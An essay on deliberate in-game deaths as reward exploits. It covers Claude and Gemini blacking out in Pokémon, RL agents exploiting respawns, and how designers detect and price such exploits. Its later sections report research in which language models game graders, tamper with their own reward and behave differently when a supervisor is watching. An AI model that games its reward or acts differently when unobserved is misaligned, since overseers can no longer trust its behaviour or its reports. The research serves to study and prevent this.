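Each step also costs money, because the developer pays for the text the model reads and writes. *Research Notes*, an account of trying several models on Pokémon Red, estimates that getting Claude through Mt. Moon would take 50,000 steps and about $1,500. That is about 3 cents per step, so a blackout that loses 1,000 steps of progress wastes about $30.

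Losing game money can matter later, though. The Safari Zone contains two items required to finish the game, and each visit costs 500. Gemini needed 17 visits in its first run and 5 in its second, or 8,500 and 2,500 in total. *Gemini 2.5* warns that a player who fails too often can get permanently stuck there. A model that had already halved its money several times would have fewer attempts.

### Gemini's poisoned context

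Google's report attributes Gemini's blackouts to what it calls "context poisoning". A false statement about the game gets into the goals or summaries, and the model rereads it every turn, treats it as fact and writes more text that agrees with it. Removing the error can take a very long time because it is in several places.

In the report's main example, which doesn't involve blackouts, Gemini spent many hours looking for an item called TEA that does not exist in Pokémon Blue. In that game, a thirsty guard lets the player pass in return for a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake, the guard wants the TEA instead, and Gemini confused the two games. It also tried to make a guard move by walking in and out of a house.

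For the second run, Zhang told Gemini to play as if it were new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events and item locations. This seems to have prevented some of the mix-ups, but it may also have deprived the model of useful knowledge at critical moments.

The report adds that context poisoning can lead to the "black-out" strategy, in which Gemini makes its whole party faint "instead of attempting to leave". It gives no place, date or number of blackouts, and does not identify the false statement behind them, so the diagnosis is plausible but hard to check. Gemini might have been pursuing an impossible goal, or it might have had a reasonable goal but wrongly concluded that it could not walk out.

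The report describes the player as returning to the "nearest" Pokémon Center after blacking out, but the game uses the last one where the player healed. In most places these are the same, but they differ when a player is crossing from one town to another, as in Mt. Moon. Near the cave's far exit, the nearest Center is the one in Cerulean City. If the game worked as the report describes, blacking out there would be a shortcut across the last part of the cave, so a model with the same misunderstanding would have a good reason to try it.

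Gemini also had episodes that the report calls panic. When its party was low on health, it repeatedly wrote that it had to heal or get out, and it sometimes stopped using its pathfinding tool. A blackout does both, since it heals the party and removes it from the cave. The report treats panic and blackouts as separate problems, but Gemini is probably more likely to choose a blackout during a long stretch of panic.

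### Right rule, wrong rule, wrong goal

In Road Runner, the agent estimated what a death was worth from its own repeated deaths in training. Murphy's playfun ran the emulator forward and checked where Bub reappeared. Claude and Gemini had neither kind of evidence, so they had to predict in words where a blackout would take them and compare that prediction with a goal that was also written in words. The prediction could be wrong even if the goal was right, and vice versa.

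| | Where the model expects to wake up | What it wants there | The error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct use | The last Center it used | To heal, or to do something nearby | None |
| Mistaken rule | Cerulean City | To continue the game | The destination |
| False goal | The Center at the cave entrance | To find a road round the mountain | The road does not exist |

Claude's second run, as viewers described it, belongs in the last row. Claude predicted the respawn point correctly and used it much as a speedrunner would, but for a pointless search. *On getting unstuck* describes the mistaken rule. The third run could be a mistaken rule or a misreading of the map after the fact. If Google's explanation is right, Gemini's blackouts fit the false goal best.

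A mistaken belief about the respawn rule can easily make blacking out look sensible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model in Mt. Moon is 600 steps from Cerulean City. Starting again from the entrance would take 1,000 steps, and getting the party knocked out takes 50. A model that knows the rule compares 600 steps with 1,050 and keeps walking.

Now suppose the model assigns probability p to waking up in Cerulean City. A blackout then takes an average of 50 + (1 − p) × 1,000 steps, which is less than 600 if p is above 0.45. At p = 0.5, the average is 550 steps, so the blackout is the better choice by the model's estimate, and the only error is in its value for p.

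Blacking out once should correct the error, because the model wakes up at the entrance and p should drop to almost zero. But the model has to recognise the entrance and write down what happened. If it mistakes the Center at the entrance for the one in Cerulean City, as Claude may have done, the failed attempt looks like a success to it, and p goes up.

A model that knows the rule can also have a good reason to black out. Suppose it is lost but has accurate notes on the route from the entrance that would let it cross the cave in 300 steps. Blacking out would then take 350 steps in all, compared with 600 for walking on. If its notes are useless and it would be just as lost the second time, it gains nothing by blacking out. Deleting the notes therefore removed the main reason another blackout could have been worthwhile.

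Lack of information does not fully explain these mistakes. *A year late claude finally beats pokemon* says that every such model has read walkthroughs of the game, and that later versions of Claude recalled where important items were. Many of those walkthroughs include the rule about blacking out. But a model may know a rule and still not apply it, especially when its notes contradict the rule. Claude was reportedly instructed to rely on those notes instead of its memories of the game.

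Gemini found a correct way to travel from an awkward position in at least one case. It was stuck on a tile of the Cycling Road because Zhang's system could not press buttons quickly enough to move off it. After four hours of failed attempts, Gemini used FLY, a move that takes the player to any previously visited town they choose. The player loses no money or health by using it.

Hamburg PokéRunners, a team in the 2025 competition that Karten and colleagues organised, instead trained a neural network to reach the first badge in Pokémon Emerald, a later game in the series. Its rewards included points for healing. If the healing that follows a blackout earned those points, the network could have learned to black out for a similar reason to the Atari agents that died. Finding the cause would then mean checking the reward, because the network produces no written notes.

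### Do stronger models do it less?

Later versions of Claude had much less trouble with Mt. Moon. Claude Opus 4.5 crossed it in about 1,000 steps, according to *a year late claude finally beats pokemon*. It then spent more than 50,000 steps in an office building because it kept ignoring a key on the floor, and another 112,000 in a mansion with a switch puzzle. Claude Opus 4.7 completed Pokémon Red in May 2026.

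The post says the newer models notice sooner when a plan is failing. That ought to reduce blackouts like those of the second run, which lasted so long because Claude never questioned its goal. But the newer models still left caves when they should have stayed. Commenters on the post say that earlier Claudes, when confused, used a move called DIG to get out, which reset the puzzles they had been solving. DIG gets the player out of a cave as a blackout would, but without taking half the money, so a model that has it doesn't need a death warp. The models still tended to start again, though, and lost progress when they did.

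Opus 4.7 never had DIG because it threw away the item that teaches the move. One commenter considers this lucky. Another thinks DIG would only have wasted time, because Opus 4.7 had kept good notes on the puzzles and could solve them again quickly. Opus 4.7 still abandoned some places on foot. For example, it turned back in a dark tunnel to get a move that lights the way, although its system already marked the walkable tiles.

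Hershey also changed the system between runs, which makes the versions hard to compare. Opus 4.7 could press more buttons in one step, zoom in on the screen and store screenshots, but it no longer had the critic, a second copy of Claude that had once broken the Mt. Moon loop. A critic doesn't always help, since Gemini's sometimes caused fixations of its own, according to Google's report.

Karten and colleagues found that models from different companies tended to fail in different ways. Claude could follow the wrong path for a long time once false information entered its context. Gemini switched back and forth between conflicting goals, and GPT models stuck to poor plans for hours or days. Claude's pattern closely resembles what happened in Mt. Moon, though deliberate blackouts are not among the failures they list. Their system includes a separate model that checks whether an objective is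 complete before the player moves on. Such a check might have caught Claude's mistaken belief that it had crossed the cave.

Newer models have gone further with less help. According to *i replicated the vision only pokemon run anthropic showcased*, Anthropic presented a run in which Claude Fable 5 completed Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, using only what was on the screen. In *SpeedrunBench* (2026), a test of how fast models play, Claude Opus 5 reached the first badge of Pokémon Blue in 160,021 frames, compared with 283,474 for GPT-5.6-sol and 477,140 for Grok 4.6. The human record is about 40,435.

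These results show that models have become much better at Pokémon, but they measure steps, hours and frames, not blackouts. Someone could test whether stronger models black out less by starting an old and a new model from the same save state deep in Mt. Moon, with the same tools and notes, and recording what each wrote before its party fainted. Counting blackouts would not be enough, because in a race against the clock, a model that understood the respawn rule perfectly might black out more often, doing so whenever the last Center it had used was where it needed to go next.

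## How designers find and price deliberate death

Claude and Gemini could black out any number of times because Pokémon does not limit lives and takes only half the player's money each time. To discourage deliberate death, game makers commonly take away items or money, put the respawn point further back, make the player wait longer, or limit the number of lives. Each method changes a different part of the break-even condition.

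In the maze from the first section, the character is 40 steps from a reward of 100 in the corner. Dying takes 10 steps and puts the character 5 steps from the corner, which makes it worth 19.1 more than going there directly. The table shows how strongly a game maker would have to apply each tool to make dying the worse choice.

| Tool | What stops the death warp in the maze | Effect on a player who dies by accident |
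|---|---|---|
| Lost items or money | A loss worth more than 19.1 | The same loss |
| Respawn point further back | More than 30 steps from the corner, instead of 5 | A longer walk |
| Longer delay | More than 35 steps, instead of 10 | A longer wait |
| Limited lives | Nothing, until the last life | The game may end sooner |

A game maker might also make it a general rule that players never respawn further on than where they died. This stops players from getting ahead by dying, but "further on" depends on where the player wants to go next. In Gestalt, a player who has just collected a valve wants to return to the central room, so a respawn point behind the character is a shortcut.

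### Closing a death warp in EVE Online

Players of EVE Online, a multiplayer space game made by CCP, used death to travel long distances. A pilot who dies wakes up in a clone at a space station. Players could move the clone to a distant station, arrange to be killed and arrive there almost at once.

In 2014, CCP decided that easy travel had made the universe of EVE Online too small. Its *Long-Distance Travel Changes Inbound* gives the example of a large warship that crosses 53 light years in four jumps, taking about two minutes. Under the rules as first announced, the same journey would take 12 jumps, and each jump would lengthen the wait before later ones. The wait after the fourth jump would be two hours, so it would be quicker to fly the rest of the way without jumping.

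Slower travel makes a death warp more valuable. If the walk in the maze took 60 steps instead of 40, the break-even penalty would rise from 19.1 to 31.3. CCP therefore closed the death warp in the same update. Pilots could normally move their clone only to the station where they were docked. CCP Greyscale (2014) explains in *Phoebe Travel Change Update* that this removes a way to "quickly teleport at will".

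CCP changed where a pilot could wake up instead of increasing the penalty for dying, an approach that works however much the journey is worth. A pilot can still leave the clone at one station, fly somewhere else and die to get back.

The change hurt new players. Many of the game's player-run corporations are based in remote, lawless regions, and recruits had used the death warp to join them. When asked whether the new rule made those regions too hard for new pilots to reach, CCP answered, "Yes, it probably does." It then added an exemption for new characters. In the final version, every character can move their clone to one of their corporation's stations once a year, and characters less than 30 days old can do so again each time they change corporation. CCP Greyscale assumed that older players could manage without more help.

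The final rule describes moving only the recruit's clone, not the pilot, so the recruit apparently still has to die to make the trip. A pilot could repeat the trip during the first 30 days by joining one corporation after another. CCP accepted a small remaining loophole to avoid shutting out the players it wanted to attract.

### Working out the price

Someone who designs a training environment also writes the agent's objective, and can therefore calculate what a death is worth:

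1. List everything that changes when the character dies, and mark the changes that could help.
2. For each place where the agent might die, estimate the value of playing on and the value of dying without a penalty.
3. Subtract the first value from the second. The result is the break-even price of a life at that place.
4. Decide whether to change the game, the objective or the training signal.
5. Train the agent again and check whether it has found another way to gain from dying.

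The cases in the earlier sections suggest what to put on the list.

| What a death changes | How the agent can gain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Place | It moves closer to a reward | The maze |
| Health | It returns fully healed | Pokémon |
| Enemies and hazards | It gets past an obstacle sooner | The level called Vertigo |
| Timer | It gets more time | Any level that restarts its clock after a death |
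| Level | It can repeat an easy stretch | Road Runner |
| Score | It earns points for the death | Q*bert |

A designer has to calculate the break-even penalty for more than one place. In the maze, dying is worth 86.0 wherever the character is, but walking is worth less from further away. The break-even penalty is 19.1 at 40 steps from the corner and 49.4 at 100 steps, and it approaches 86.0 as the distance grows. At fewer than 15 steps it is negative, so the agent needs no penalty there.

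The next table shows what happens at 40 steps with different penalties and rewards.

| Reward in the corner | Penalty for a death | Value of walking | Value of dying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 66.9 | 71.0 | Die |
| 100 | 25 | 66.9 | 61.0 | Walk |
| 200 | 25 | 133.8 | 147.0 | Die |
| 200 | 40 | 133.8 | 132.0 | Walk |

A penalty of 15 is too small. A penalty of 25 works until someone doubles the reward, which raises the break-even price to 38.2.

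The penalty needed to deter deliberate death also depends on how well the agent plays. In the invented Road Runner example, an agent that earns 400 points per life on Level 2 gains 600 by dying, while one that earns 900 gains only 100. A designer who calculates the penalty from a fully trained agent may therefore set it too low for the same agent earlier in training, when it is most likely to get stuck.

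A very high penalty can also deter the agent from risks the designer wants it to take. For example, a jump in the maze might shorten the route from 40 steps to 20 but kill the character half the time. With no penalty, a successful jump is worth 81.8 and a failed one 86.0, for an average of 83.9. Each point of penalty lowers that average by half a point, so the agent attempts the jump only if the penalty is below 34.0. A designer who wants the agent to take this risk but not to die on purpose has to choose a penalty between 19.1 and 34.0.

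Changing the game avoids this calculation. With a respawn point more than 30 steps from the corner, the agent walks whether the reward is 100 or 200. But the agent is then training on a different game, which is a problem for researchers who want to compare scores on the original. A penalty leaves the game unchanged but may need adjusting whenever the rewards change. Ranking survival strictly first requires no penalty, but it makes the agent refuse even tiny risks. Life-loss termination adjusts to the rewards, but it trains the agent as if losing one life ended the game. Where the game records no lost life, as in Q*bert, a designer has to change the game or find another way to detect the death.

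### Rewards that a death makes available again

Designers often give an agent small rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping, because a single reward at the end of a long game is hard to learn from. Krakovna and colleagues warn that such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". A potential is a number the designer assigns to each state, such as how close the character is to the corner. The agent's extra reward at each step is then the discount factor times the potential of the new state, minus the potential of the old one.

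If an agent receives 1 point for every step towards the corner, and dying returns it to a point 20 steps behind, it can walk the same stretch again for another 20 points. A potential-based reward subtracts those 20 points when the character respawns, so the agent gains nothing by repeating the stretch, ignoring discounting.

For the same reason, a potential-based reward cannot serve as a penalty for dying. Such a penalty works only by changing which policy is best. Suppose the designer assigns a potential of 30 to each remaining life, and the agent starts with three. If the agent loses one life, the shaping reward subtracts 30 immediately and another 60 when the game ends and the potential drops to zero. If the agent keeps all three, it subtracts 90 at the end. The totals are equal, and they remain equal with discounting. In the maze, the agent would still prefer dying by 19.1.

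*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how a small reward for progress can ruin an agent's behaviour. Its example has three states. At each step, an agent in the common state has a small chance of reaching an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point. From there it can move to the goal, which earns a large reward and returns it to the common state.

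If the chance is one in fifteen and the goal is worth 20, the best policy earns about 1.1 points per step. If the designer mistakenly gives a reward above 1.25 for being in the intermediate state, the agent does best by staying there forever. It collects that reward at every step but loses 1 point each time by the designer's real standard, which is the worst possible result.

The problem arises when the agent can easily return to a rewarded intermediate step but can only rarely reach the goal. A respawn can create this situation by putting the agent back in front of an easy stretch. It can also happen without a death. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent in Montezuma's Revenge that stayed at the top of a ladder because its learned reward function rewarded it for getting close to the key.

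### Finding exploits before release

A designer can use a learning agent as an automated playtester. Chrabaszcz and colleagues' agents found a previously unreported scoring bug in Q*bert by accident. An agent used for playtesting should train without a death penalty or life-loss termination, since either could hide an exploit. It also helps to keep copies of the agent from several stages of training, because an exploit like the one in Road Runner is useful mainly to weaker players.

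If the playtester finds nothing, the game may be sound or the playtester may not be good enough. A designer can test the playtester by adding a known exploit to a copy of the game. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a similar design, in which researchers built four games for language models, each with a deliberate loophole. In one kind of game, the model could tamper with its own reward. The models often learned to use the loopholes during reinforcement learning without being told to.

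In a platform game, the designer might add a respawn point close to the exit and train ten agents. If seven learn to die so that they respawn there, each run has roughly a 70% chance of finding an exploit of similar difficulty, and three runs would all miss it only 2.7% of the time. If two of the ten learn it, three runs would all miss it about half the time, so finding no exploit in three runs on the real game would be weak evidence that none exists.

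The designer also needs a way to recognise when an agent has found an exploit. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) trained agents on one measure and judged them on a second, hidden one. Their environments are grids of at most 10 by 10 cells. In several, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, with a limit of 100 steps.

In one environment, a box blocks the agent's path. The reward ignores the box, but the hidden measure subtracts 5 points if the agent leaves it against a wall and 10 if it leaves it in a corner, where the agent cannot move it back. If pushing the box into a corner saved two steps, the agent's reward would be 2 points higher and its hidden score 8 points lower. Leike and colleagues tested two standard learning agents, which learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden measure where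 it differed from the reward. The researchers expected this because neither agent's training included the hidden measure.

The same method would work for deliberate deaths. In the maze, the designer could leave the reward unchanged and subtract 30 from the hidden score for each avoidable death.

| Policy | Reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 |
| Walk | 66.9 | 66.9 |
| Die | 86.0 | 56.0 |

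Standing still scores worst on both measures, as it should. Leike and colleagues also designed their hidden measures so that doing nothing can score lower than reaching the goal unsafely. If the designer added the 30-point deduction to the reward, it would become an ordinary penalty, and the designer would have no separate measure to check the result against. However, a hidden measure detects only the problems its designer thought of, and Leike and colleagues had to write a new one for each environment.

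Designers can also examine the parts of the agent's value estimates. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes a way to divide the reward into parts and learn a separate value for each. In the maze with a penalty of 25, a designer would see that dying is worth 86.0 for the corner and −25 for the lost life. The total of 61.0 is only 5.9 below the value of walking, so a modest increase in the reward would make the penalty too small to prevent deliberate death.

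An easier test is to record rewards and deaths throughout training. An agent that is learning to play better usually earns more reward and dies less often, so if both rise, the designer should look at where the deaths happen. The test can give false alarms, because a better agent also reaches harder levels and may die more often there.

Some exploits also don't show up in the number of deaths per game. In the Road Runner example, the agent loses all three lives in every game whether or not it uses the exploit, but with the exploit, two of those deaths happen near the end of Level 1. Deaths per thousand steps, together with a map of where the deaths occur, would therefore be more informative than deaths per game.

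### A fault or good play

Once a designer has found a profitable death, people may still disagree about whether to remove it. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum. The 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played in a game against Lee Sedol, which surprised experts and helped it win, is at one end. A robot arm is at the other. Researchers rewarded it for raising the underside of a red block, expecting it to stack the block on a blue one, but it flipped the red block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues say the two kinds of solution can't be told apart objectively, because the difference lies in what the designer wanted.

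If the aim is a high score, a death that raises the score is good play. A researcher comparing learning algorithms on Road Runner should not penalise the one that found this exploit, although its score is then weak evidence of whether the agent can play Level 2.

Whether deliberate death counts as human-like play depends on which humans the designer has in mind. An agent that dies on purpose in Chack'n Pop plays like the player klmz, but not like most people who put a coin in the arcade machine. The designer could record the intended players and compare where and how often they and the agent die.

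If the designer wants an agent that avoids irreversible harm in general, dying on purpose is a fault even in a game that doesn't penalise it. The agent may later work somewhere without a respawn point, like the robot in Leike's example that drives off a cliff. It then makes sense to penalise deaths in every training game, including those where a good player would die on purpose, although one drawback is lower scores.

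CCP's fourth aim was to make distance matter. By that standard, the death warp was a fault, even though it broke no rule and many players found it useful.

Krakovna and colleagues also point out that a better learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one misses. For years, a game can therefore seem to give agents no reason to die on purpose, until someone trains a stronger agent on it.

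### Patching one exploit at a time

Fixing exploits one at a time can work well for an agent that learns a single game. The designer fixes one, retrains the agent and looks for the next, until the remaining exploits are too rare or too small to matter. Marklund and colleagues doubt that this is enough in more complex settings. They imagine an AI therapist that keeps its patients doing easy exercises because it is rewarded for each one. Its developer would fix that behaviour, but the therapist might then exploit a different intermediate step, so the researchers would prefer a general solution.

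Another difficulty, raised by recent work on language models, is that a patch may teach a model what its training rewards without changing what it is trying to do. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models act on their beliefs about the grader, the program or model that scores their answers. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but stray text in the request indicates that the grader rewards even ones, and the model answers 4.

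To measure this tendency, they trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain coding style and someone else, such as the model's developer, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy used the style in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the "grader gap" would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper, explains that the documents have to include an opposing preference because a model trained only on the grader's preference might adopt the style on the assumption that users liked it too.

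Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while gaps between other authorities stayed small. In a test where a model had to break a promise to finish a task, the late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on its beliefs about what the grader rewarded. The researchers warn that training against bad behaviour "may only update the model's beliefs about what is rewarded".

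In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after this kind of training. The increase in o3 may therefore depend on how much or what kind of reinforcement learning a model receives.

The result also has little bearing on an agent like DQN, which has no beliefs about a grader and learns only that a fatal move has a low value. It matters more for a language model trained by reinforcement learning to play many games. If its designers penalise blackouts in one game, the model might learn to avoid them generally, or only where it expects a penalty.

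A test from *AI Safety Gridworlds* could help show whether a model has learned anything more general than the penalty for dying. In the test, the agent can take a shortcut and is punished for it only if a supervisor is present, which happens in half the games. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there, and the designers want it to behave the same way in both cases. A designer could adapt this to deliberate deaths by announcing in half the games that the penalty is off. A model that walks when the penalty is on and dies on purpose when it is off has learned only the penalty.

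Training on more games could make the problem worse. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more varied reinforcement learning favours reward-seeking, even if the tendency is very rare at first. Suppose ten games each have a different death exploit. A habit of using one particular exploit helps in one game, while a habit of looking for whatever earns reward helps in all ten. If training on a game doubles the frequency of every habit that helps there, the narrow habit doubles once and the general one doubles ten times, a 1,024-fold increase. Even if the narrow habit starts out a hundred times as common as the general one, the general one ends up about five times as common as the narrow one.

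Patching one of the games removes the benefit of the narrow habit in that game. It does nothing to slow the general habit of looking for reward, because the agent can still use that habit to find the new best route. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause and not only each behaviour as it appears.

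Designers can already check how far their patches carry over to other games. They could penalise deliberate deaths in nine games, leave a tenth out of training and count the deaths there. The tenth game should have a respawn rule that makes dying advantageous, and the model should know the rule. Otherwise, it might stay alive only because it has not noticed that dying would help.
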